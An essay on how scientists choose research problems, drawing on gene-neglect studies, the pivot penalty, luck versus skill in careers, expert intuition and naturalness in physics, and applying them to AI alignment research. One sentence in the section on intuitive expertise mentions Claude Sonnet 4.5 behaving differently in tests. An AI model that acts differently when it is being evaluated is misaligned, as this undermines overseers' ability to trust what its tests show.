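### Why so many genes go unstudied

Geneticists have some independent evidence about which genes matter, so they can check more directly whether scientists neglect important subjects. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 5% of human protein-coding genes accounted for half of the publications, and that 27% of all human protein-coding genes had never been studied in a full publication.

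To find out why, they combined data from 36 sources and described each gene by 430 properties, such as its length and how much of its protein certain cells contain. They trained a model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each of the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64. A model with only 15 of the properties did almost as well, and other scientists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on matching genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

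An early start also made a large difference. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Scientists did favour important genes. The most studied ones were roughly three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or other trait in large genetic surveys. But they received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar mixture in yeast research. Biologists tended to study important subjects earlier, but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones.

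Biologists neglected the gene C1orf106 even though it had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote about it, experiments finally showed that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often pick out little-known ones, but *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that researchers tend to drop them when they summarise and write up the results. These researchers had evidence that a gene might matter but chose to write about a more familiar one.

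The COVID-19 pandemic did not change this habit much, at least at first. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers largely passed over genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease, unless scientists had already studied them heavily before the pandemic. The study was done early in the pandemic and could not establish how important each gene was.

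### The cost of changing direction

Funders can try to move scientists to a neglected topic by paying for work on it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this with targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. The economist Kyle Myers compared scientists' earlier publications with the aims of each competition and looked at who applied. He then estimated how much money it took to persuade scientists to apply when the topic was unfamiliar.

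Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that getting a scientist to change their research by 30% would take about $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. Scientists often make changes of that size, but using money to induce them is expensive. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists strongly preferred topics they knew. Being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile.

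Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who missed out because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their work was closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. But in the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers found that the programmes may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

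Scientists have good reason to be reluctant, according to Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a study that Nature published in 2025. They measured how far each new paper departed from its author's previous three years of work by comparing the journals it cited:

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_old‖)

Each R is a list of how often the work cites each journal. Φ is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites entirely different ones.

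Hill and colleagues found that scientists' papers were less likely to be highly cited when they moved further from the scientists' earlier work. Across 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015, those that moved the least had a 7.4% chance of being among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% for those that moved the most. The difference was smaller but still present between papers by the same person. The pattern appeared in 93% of fields and has grown stronger over five decades. Patents show a similar pattern, and they also have lower stock market value when they move further from the inventor's earlier work.

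Reputation explains only part of the penalty for changing direction. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, the penalty was about 28% less steep but still large. Papers far from an author's earlier work often combined ideas in unusual ways but had little grounding in the field's established knowledge. Researchers may also change direction because their old work has stalled, which would exaggerate the penalty. But scientists who moved into Covid research had an outside reason, and their papers showed the penalty too.

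The biologist Brandon Ogbunu objects that the foundational work in science comes from people who changed fields, and gives Darwin's *The Origin of Species* as an example. A few such successes are compatible with a large average penalty for changing direction, though Hill and colleagues found that big changes were even rarer among the most cited 0.1% of papers. But citations are a poor measure of whether a move was worthwhile, because someone who leaves a crowded topic for a neglected but important one might do more good despite being cited less.

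### How much room this leaves for taste

All these studies found that scientists tend to stay near what they and their colleagues already know. Training and available tools are obvious causes. A biologist can start right away on a gene if the reagents for it are already sold. Advisers also pass the habit on. In *Risky Business*, Musser (2026) describes how a prospective adviser planned ten years of Ogbunu's career for him, beginning with "Pick the virus family". Ogbunu now thinks it was good advice for a broken system.

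Researchers say funders won't pay for risky work, and funders say researchers won't propose it, according to Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies how science works. A study of 13,000 American academics suggests that job security also affects what researchers work on. After getting tenure, those in subjects such as mathematics and economics published less and explored new topics more, while those in laboratory subjects kept publishing at the same rate. AI tools may also be making researchers more cautious, since a study of 41 million papers found that the tools favoured well-established fields.

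This is a problem for people who want to trust taste. A cell biologist may feel that a gene is promising when she is actually responding to the abundance of its protein and the availability of reagents. If so, her feeling contains little information about the gene's importance, and a funder could have predicted it from data on those two factors.

But the predictions are much less precise about individuals than they sound. A rank correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about two-fifths of the variation in the rankings (0.64² ≈ 0.41). Much of the improvement to 0.87 came from counting papers on similar genes in animals, which also result from scientists' choices. The model predicts the total attention a gene gets, but it can't predict which biologist will study the gene or which of many possible questions she will ask, and taste might matter most in choosing the question.

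Choosing an easy gene can also be good judgment. Hamming held that a problem isn't important unless someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Passing over a gene like C1orf106 is harder to defend, because the evidence of its importance was strong and the experiments turned out to be possible.

Defenders of taste can also blame the demand for reasons, since most of these scientists had to justify their projects to funders, who may have pushed them towards familiar subjects. What happened after tenure fits this explanation. However, Stoeger and colleagues found the same concentration on a few genes in NIH grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data. Dropping that requirement apparently wasn't enough to widen the range of genes studied, though applicants still had to get a proposal past reviewers.

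### Wentworth's streetlight

Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have a similar habit. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On his account, a researcher glances at one of the central problems, sees nowhere to start, flinches and goes back to something easier. She then finds a justification for the easier work, and if someone talks her out of that justification, she finds another. Wentworth mostly takes it as given that such work has come to dominate the field, and says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree.

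Several commenters disagreed. One doubted that the flinching happens, because researchers tend to win respect for pointing out a new difficulty. He thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. He argued that they were smart and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help, and would have noticed. Another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things.

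These two impressions don't necessarily conflict, because work can be both comfortable and useful. The commenters also knew different people, and the first said researchers he didn't know were probably doing worse. Neither had a way to check whose judgment of usefulness was right.

Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem when the problem also matters. Suppose one project has a 2% chance of reducing the risk from AI by ten units, and another has a 50% chance of reducing it by one unit. The second is worth more on average, with an expected reduction of 0.5 units compared with 0.2. Wentworth's criticism applies if the second project wouldn't reduce the risk even if it worked, or if so many people are already working on it that one more makes no difference. Researchers who say only that a problem is tractable haven't ruled out either possibility.

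One critic of the field said researchers rarely insist that their work will solve alignment. When he explains why it is insufficient, they tell him it could still be part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. He thinks fitting into a larger solution is itself a difficult requirement, and that researchers who don't know the details of that solution have done nothing to meet it, though he usually ends the conversation before saying so. His requirement seems too strict as a general rule. Stoeger and colleagues found that work on flies and yeast strongly influenced the discovery of human genes, and the biologists who did that work could hardly have known how it would fit in.

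Another participant, who largely shared Wentworth's view, conceded that a big, immature science may do well when many people work on tractable problems. He thought the field as it stood in 2024 would solve the real problems eventually, but he objected that alignment has a "cruel deadline" and that the solution depends on aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. People who expect dangerous systems later, or who think early AI systems can help with the hard parts, have less reason to worry that researchers favor tractable problems.

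Alignment seems to have no equivalent of the gene studies, so Wentworth's claim rests on impressions. DeepMind's interpretability team has nearly the opposite worry, that too many people will choose undirected work because they enjoy it. Someone could test both claims by sorting a few thousand alignment papers by topic and measuring how closely the number of papers on each topic tracks the availability of open models, ready-made code and a score to improve. Sparse autoencoders had all three by 2024 and attracted many researchers.

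Such a study could show how strongly convenience affects what people work on, but not whether they neglect important problems. Stoeger and colleagues could compare the attention genes received with genetic evidence of their importance that didn't depend on biologists' opinions. For alignment problems, the only measure of importance so far is the judgment of alignment researchers.

If Wentworth is right, persuading researchers to leave easier problems won't be enough. Judging by the pivot penalty, someone who moves to a central theoretical problem after five years of training models would probably do worse work for a while. Myers's results suggest that a single grant may not keep her there. Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists to change their laboratory's focus without expecting papers in return. An alignment funder could offer one, perhaps a year's salary to learn a new area.

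## Whether a celebrated record shows skill or luck

Alignment researchers have no independent measure of which problems matter, so a funder deciding whose taste to trust will probably look at what each person has achieved. For example, assessors for the Alignment Project weighed each team's record. A record is better evidence than a researcher's confidence in her own hunches. How much better depends on how many other people were trying, and on whether one success helps produce the next.

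### Eighty-six lucky researchers

Suppose 10,000 researchers each choose five projects. None of them has any skill at choosing, and every project has a 10% chance of success. The chance that a given researcher succeeds three or more times is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

so about 86 of them will. Each of the 86 can truthfully describe seeing promise in three projects that worked, and an interviewer would find habits that many of them share. This is survivorship bias again, because plenty of the other 9,914 have the same habits and nobody asks them. On their next project, the 86 still have a 10% chance each, so about nine will succeed. A smaller field produces fewer of these people, but 500 researchers with the same odds would still include about four.

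The example assumes that skill doesn't exist, so it can't show that real records are luck. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers choose well and succeed 30% of the time. Then about 163 of them and 77 of the others will have three or more successes. About two-thirds of these 240 people are skilled, and if a funder backed them all, 24% of their next projects would succeed, compared with 12% for researchers in general. If only 100 of the 10,000 choose well, about one in six of those with three or more successes is skilled. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the situation in alignment research.

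### Copying people who succeeded

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. According to Krakovsky (2004), he became interested in the problem at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities, since an entrepreneur who gives up early or can't raise money never loses much.

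Risky strategies look better to people who study only successes. Firms that take big risks tend to do either very well or very badly, and the ones that do badly close or change course. Among the top firms that remain, risk-taking therefore seems to improve performance. Denrell adds that even when people know as much about failures as about successes, they call the same behaviour visionary if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. A researcher who spends three years on an idea her colleagues dislike will seem determined or stubborn depending on whether it works.

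Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) examined professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal and found that a striking success can even be a bad sign. The analyst with the highest number of correct predictions of unusual outcomes, six, was the least accurate overall. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). In one period the most accurate forecaster was Sung Won Sohn, who had expected high inflation partly because a Californian manufacturer couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

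Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a few signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

In research, unlike in forecasting, one important success can make up for many failures, each of which may take six months. A funder could therefore sensibly back someone who is usually wrong, but would still want that person to succeed more often than others who take similar long shots. One or two famous successes can't show that, and the funder would also need to know about the failures.

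### Remembering a hunch after it worked

People may also misremember how good a hunch looked at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who didn't know the result.

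Fischhoff repeated this with other stories and groups. Learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. When he asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the gap fell only to 9.2 points.

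Attempts to repeat that last experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful attempt by Chen and colleagues, who found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small difference (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the bias may therefore depend a lot on the people and the materials.

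Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Hamming could have made the same mistake when he claimed, two decades after Feynman won a Nobel Prize, that he had known at Los Alamos that Feynman would win one. A researcher's colleagues can also make it when they recall that everyone could see she was onto something.

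### Counting every paper

Researchers who study careers can avoid some of these problems by counting all of a scientist's papers, including forgotten ones. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues did this for 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first ten years.

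Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn won it for work published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists' biggest successes tend to come in the first 20 years of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues attributed this to how many papers the physicists published each year.

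Some physicists nevertheless had much more success than others throughout their careers. Sinatra and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

c₁₀ = Q × p

Here c₁₀ is the number of citations after ten years. The factor p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and follows the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same throughout a career. The estimate of Q uses the average logarithm of the scientist's citation counts, so one huge success has little effect on it. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. Someone with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to get about 250 citations, while someone with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30.

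Q was also stable over a career. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Q was better than total citations, the number of papers or the citations to a scientist's best paper at picking out Nobel laureates.

These results are hard to explain if success is pure luck. They also show how long a record has to be before it says much about a person. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p was 0.93 and that of Q only 0.21. If the model is right, the share of the differences between scientists' average results that comes from Q, when each has n papers, is

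0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This gives 18% for one paper, 53% for five and 92% for fifty. Most alignment researchers have probably finished far fewer than fifty projects.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) found much the same pattern in film, music and books. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that people's best works tend to come close together, during a streak that can begin at any point in a career. A funder who backs someone because of a run of successes may therefore be paying for a streak that has already ended.

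### Why the personal factor need not be taste

In Sinatra and colleagues' model, everyone picks projects at random from the same range of potential, and Q measures how much a scientist makes of whatever project they pick. So Q in this model isn't skill at choosing problems, though defenders of taste might like to think of it that way.

Citation counts can't show which interpretation is right. Suppose a physicist's choice of problems multiplies her citations by T and her skill in carrying out the work multiplies them by E. Then

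c₁₀ = (T × E) × p

and Q is simply T × E. A physicist with superb taste and average technique could have the same Q as one with average taste and superb technique. Q could also include the advantages of a famous university, a large field or a well-known name. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how much education, institution or gender contributes. They also point out that they studied people who had survived in academia for decades, leaving out those who quit early.

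In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), the physicist Mikhail Simkin built a model in which nobody has any talent and found that early luck was enough to produce apparent stars. He simulated 1,000 scientists who each wrote 25 papers. Most citations in the simulation were copied from earlier ones, and a citation to a paper was more likely to be copied if the paper's author already had more citations in total. In more than half of his runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. He calculates that the chance of this would be about 0.2% if the author made no difference to citations.

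Simkin also notes that a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists includes only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics and leaves out Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But he accepts that citations aren't completely random, since fewer than 1% of mathematicians overall are on the list. His simulation shows that reputation could produce lasting differences between scientists, but not that it produced the ones Sinatra and colleagues found.

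Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate lasting differences from momentum. They measured programmers' contributions to open-source software by how many other software packages came to depend on them. If a programmer has a lasting advantage, her first project should resemble her twentieth in impact about as much as it resembles her second. If one success temporarily boosts the next, the resemblance should fade. They therefore fitted the correlation r between projects k places apart to

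r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where A is the lasting part and Bρᵏ the part that fades. In their main analysis, the lasting part accounted for about a fifth of the correlation. This share isn't reliable, because it rose to 35% or even 100% when they handled a gap in the data differently. They also warn against reading the lasting part as ability, since a programmer's visibility and position on the platform could produce it too.

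Alignment is a small field where people know each other, so reputation could easily have a similar effect. When a well-known researcher starts on a topic, talented newcomers may join her and funders may pay for follow-up work. The topic then produces more good results than if someone unknown had chosen it.

Careers in physics also give little support to the idea that taste improves steadily with experience. If it did, and nothing else changed, physicists' best papers would tend to come late, but they don't. Scientists may learn most of their taste before they publish anything. Alternatively, their taste may keep improving while their energy declines, or citations may be too crude a measure to detect the improvement.

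### Where experience produces good intuition

If a record can't settle whether someone has good taste, a funder can ask whether she has had a fair chance to acquire it. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about when to trust experts' intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, and Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The situation has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

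Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the signs they had identified to train new nurses.

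Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that could predict it. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasters fail it too. People in both groups can still feel very sure of their judgments. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would perform. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

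Experimental taste in alignment meets the conditions for reliable intuition fairly well. A researcher who trains and tests models can run hundreds of experiments a year, and she often learns the same day whether she was right about a bug or a strange result. The same mistakes tend to recur, so she can learn to recognise them. Her intuition is less reliable when models begin to behave differently in tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or when a new generation of models doesn't follow old patterns.

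Problem choice is much harder to learn from practice, at least when it depends on judging importance. Researchers get feedback on only a few projects each year, and it mostly concerns whether a project produced a publishable result, not whether it will make a much more capable system safer. It is also unclear whether anything visible at the start of a project reliably predicts its effect on safety, and if nothing does, more practice won't improve a researcher's judgment of importance.

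The feedback a researcher does get may even teach her the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a famous researcher's interest might draw people to a topic, and if their work makes it flourish, she might conclude that she had spotted its promise.

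Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among stockbrokers and people who select staff. A physicist can be excellent at solving problems without being equally good at choosing them. Skill at choosing problems can also be uneven. An experienced alignment researcher has probably seen enough projects stall to recognise one that will, so her sense that a project is feasible deserves more trust than her sense that it is important, even if she feels equally confident about both.

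### Simple rules and their limits

Someone who doubts a researcher's intuition still needs another way to choose. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the experts had. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

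Formulas do well partly because they are consistent, while people often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

This evidence supports explicit rules over unaided judgment when outcomes are hard to predict, but alignment lacks much of what a good formula needs. According to Kahneman and Klein, people designing a formula need confidence in their list of factors, a reliable measure of success, a set of similar past cases, and conditions stable enough that the formula won't become obsolete. Nobody can fit a formula for importance without knowing which past projects were important, and new models keep changing what alignment researchers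 study. Sherburn's eleven heuristics are a checklist, not a statistical formula, and nobody seems to have compared projects chosen with them to projects chosen without them.

Goldberg's method is easier to borrow because he built his models from clinicians' judgments and needed the correct diagnoses only to test the models. A team could ask a researcher to rate fifty old proposals, then fit a formula that estimates how much weight she gives to features such as cost or similarity to earlier work. The formula would apply her judgment more consistently than she does. It would also repeat her biases and miss any feature the team hadn't included, such as an odd graph that made the Assistant project seem promising.

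Formulas are more promising for narrower predictions, such as whether a team will finish on time, because funders can collect hundreds of cases with known outcomes. For deciding what matters, Kahneman and Klein suggest a less formal aid, which Klein calls a premortem. Before committing to a plan, team members imagine that the project has been a disaster, spend two minutes each writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Christiano does something similar alone when he looks for stories in which a training method fails. In a group, a junior researcher can say that the famous person's project was never going to matter, because everyone has been asked to explain how it failed.

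## Beauty as a guide in theoretical physics

Particle theorists can wait decades for an experiment to test an idea, so they get little of the quick, clear feedback that trains good intuition. Many have chosen problems partly by how beautiful the ideas seemed, and for a long time they largely agreed on which ideas were beautiful. In the 2010s the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, tested some of the expectations that came from this shared taste.

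### What physicists mean by beauty

A theory has symmetry if its equations stay the same when something changes, such as the direction an observer faces. It is simple if it needs few assumptions. It unifies if it explains apparently separate things with one set of laws, as Maxwell's equations did for electricity, magnetism and light. It is natural if physicists don't have to adjust its numbers with extreme precision to match what they observe.

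In *Naturally Speaking*, Giudice (2008) distinguishes the numerical naturalness that physicists can calculate from a looser sense of simplicity and beauty that they can't. He relates the looser sense to what Sir Henry Dale called "the subconscious reasoning which we call instinctive judgement", which is close to what alignment researchers mean by taste.

### Three successes

Einstein wanted the laws of physics to take the same form for every observer, however they were moving. This led him in 1915 to general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions found that the Sun bends starlight by about the predicted amount. When someone asked Einstein what he would have done if the result had contradicted his theory, he said he would have "felt sorry for the dear Lord". But he also had another reason to be confident, because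 the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It had extra solutions that seemed to make no physical sense, but Dirac kept the equation. He first suggested that the extra solutions described protons, which was wrong, and in 1931 he predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson discovered this particle, now called the positron, the next year.

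By the early 1960s experimenters had discovered dozens of particles with no obvious order. Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetry to arrange them in patterns, noticed a gap in one, and predicted the missing particle, which experimenters found in 1964. That year he and George Zweig independently proposed that all these particles consist of smaller ones, now called quarks.

People tell these stories because the ideas worked. Dirac also noticed that several huge numbers in physics are all close to 10⁴⁰, and concluded that gravity must weaken as the universe ages. Giudice explains that if this were true, the Sun would once have been hot enough to boil the oceans, when the Earth already had life. *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009) says that Dirac's love of mathematical beauty often led him into "scientifically sterile byways".

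In all three successes, experimenters also checked an important prediction within about four years. Physicists who relied on naturalness had to wait about thirty.

### The puzzle of the Higgs boson's mass

The Standard Model is the theory of all the known particles and forces except gravity. One of its particles, the Higgs boson, has a mass of 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton. According to quantum theory, short-lived "virtual" particles in empty space change the square of this mass by about

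δm² = κΛ²

Here Λ is the highest energy at which the theory still works, and Giudice puts κ at around 0.01. If the Standard Model works up to the energy where gravity becomes strong, about 10¹⁹ GeV, the correction is about 10³⁶ GeV². The observed value of m² is about 10⁴ GeV², so something would have to cancel the correction to about one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre wide.

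Physicists who found such a coincidence unbelievable could assume no special cancellation and solve the formula for Λ. This gives about 125/√0.01 = 1,250 GeV, or a little over 1 TeV. New particles should therefore appear at roughly that energy, which the LHC could reach.

Supersymmetry was the most popular suggestion for what they would be. It gives every known particle a heavier partner whose effect on the Higgs mass cancels most of the original particle's effect. The remaining effect grows with the square of the partners' masses, so the theory solves the problem neatly only if the partners aren't much heavier than 1 TeV. Supersymmetry also offered a candidate for dark matter and made the strengths of three forces meet at a single high energy.

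Giudice (2017), in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, adds that naturalness was popular partly because it pointed to energies within reach of existing colliders. Physicists may therefore have liked it partly for convenience, as biologists like genes for which reagents already exist.

### What the collider found

At breakfast near Chicago in 2003, the physicist Fabiola Gianotti asked what the LHC would discover. Her colleague Guido Altarelli answered that it would find nothing except the Higgs boson. He has been right so far, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because it is a single forecast, recalled in 2017 by Giudice, a friend who was at the breakfast.

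The LHC's experimenters announced the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no supersymmetric particle. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, reported no excess over the Standard Model's predictions. In simplified models, the search excluded charginos, one kind of supersymmetric partner, with masses up to 1,120 GeV, and partners of the electron and its relatives up to 700 GeV. For one supersymmetric scenario, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing LZ-Motivated TeV Higgsino Dark Matter through Heavier Sparticles at LHC*, put the lower limit on the mass of the gluon's partner at about 2.2 TeV. They estimate that the upgraded LHC could raise this limit only to 2.5 or 2.6 TeV. CERN shut the machine down for that upgrade in the summer of 2026, as Banks (2026) reported in *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*.

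Supersymmetry has become less attractive but has not been ruled out. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), known solutions now generally need adjustment finer than one part in a hundred. That is awkward for theorists who wanted none, but it is much less extreme than one part in 10³².

There has also been one hint of something new. In September 2026 the team running LUX-ZEPLIN, an underground dark matter detector, announced a single collision that they had great difficulty explaining by ordinary causes, according to Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026). Freese and Theodosopoulos (2026), in *Higgsino dark matter interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV nuclear-recoil event*, suggested that a supersymmetric partner of the Higgs boson had caused it. The event's significance was 2.6 sigma, meaning that known causes would produce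 something as odd in about one in 200 such experiments. Physicists normally want odds of one in millions before they announce a discovery. Pospelov and Ramani (2026), in *Strong constraints on Higgsino dark matter from solar capture*, found that solar neutrino data rule out the main version of this explanation, though other physicists still defend variants. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites at least ten explanations from that September alone, which shows how easily theorists can fit a theory to one event.

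### Hossenfelder's argument

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that the pursuit of beauty had led her field astray. *Screams for Explanation* (Hossenfelder, 2018) gives the technical part of the argument.

She says physicists need to know how probable the alternatives were before they can call a number unlikely. They usually assume, often without saying so, that a constant could have fallen anywhere in a range about 1 wide, and conclude that a value of 10⁻¹⁴ would be an amazing coincidence. If they had assumed a range 10⁻¹⁴ wide, the same value would look typical. "We get out what we put in," she writes. Nobody can measure the right range, because physicists can observe only one set of laws.

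Her example of the mistake is an old objection to the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it did, the stars should seem to shift during the year. Nobody could see a shift, so the stars would have to be so far away that the distance seemed absurd. They are that far away, and astronomers no longer find this strange because they have learned how stars form and spread out.

Defenders of naturalness cite three successes, but Hossenfelder accepts only one as a prediction: the charm quark, which theorists predicted from a naturalness argument in 1970. In the other two cases, she says, physicists recognised a naturalness problem only after they had found the new particle. She also counts three failures, including the Higgs mass. Giudice would call the Higgs mass an unsolved problem, since a doctor who can't find the right diagnosis hasn't shown that the patient is well. But if every failure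 is treated as an unsolved problem, no failure can count as evidence against naturalness.

Two physicists who tried to measure naturalness in 1995 acknowledged this gap in the argument, writing that their result was partly arbitrary because they had to choose a probability distribution. Hossenfelder says that physicists stopped discussing this in later papers. *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), a history of the idea, concludes that it became extremely popular without ever having a coherent definition. So physicists could share a taste for naturalness while meaning different things by it.

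### Replies to Hossenfelder

*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019), a thesis, responds directly to Hossenfelder. It defends naturalness as the expectation that physics at large scales won't depend sensitively on details at much smaller ones, and argues that this is a reasonable inference whether or not anyone finds it beautiful. Hossenfelder agrees that astronomers can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing what its electrons are doing. But she points out that electrons can move differently, whereas nobody can change the constants of nature. The Moon example therefore doesn't establish that large-scale physics is insensitive to the values of those constants.

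Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, sets out the reasoning as explicit premises:

1. At very high energies, nature follows a theory of the familiar kind.
2. Something like chance fixed that theory's constants, with no regard for their effects at low energies.
3. Many heavy particles exist that nobody has discovered.

If extreme coincidences don't happen, these premises imply a Higgs boson far heavier than the real one, so at least one premise must be false. If supersymmetry is correct, the first premise is false. Someone who thinks the constants could not have been different rejects the second, and Wells accepts that this person then has no problem to solve.

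Wells also thinks the hope of finding supersymmetry at the LHC was never "a rigorous theorem". Physicists had asked for the lowest partner mass at which fine adjustment would start to bother them, and the answer was about 1 TeV. If they had asked for the mass at which such adjustment surely couldn't occur in nature, they might have said 1,000 TeV. Wells can defend supersymmetry against the null results this way, but only by admitting that the prediction for the LHC depended on what made physicists uncomfortable. Much of the argument was written down, but the number that mattered most to the people planning experiments still came from taste.

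Others reply that physicists had no better guide. In *Lost in Math?*, a review of her book, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2019) thinks she makes physicists sound more naive than they are, since they treat beauty only as a fallible aid. Wells (2018), in *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism*, warns that rejecting every criterion that goes beyond the data would have severe implications, since a theorist has to choose somehow among the many theories that fit.

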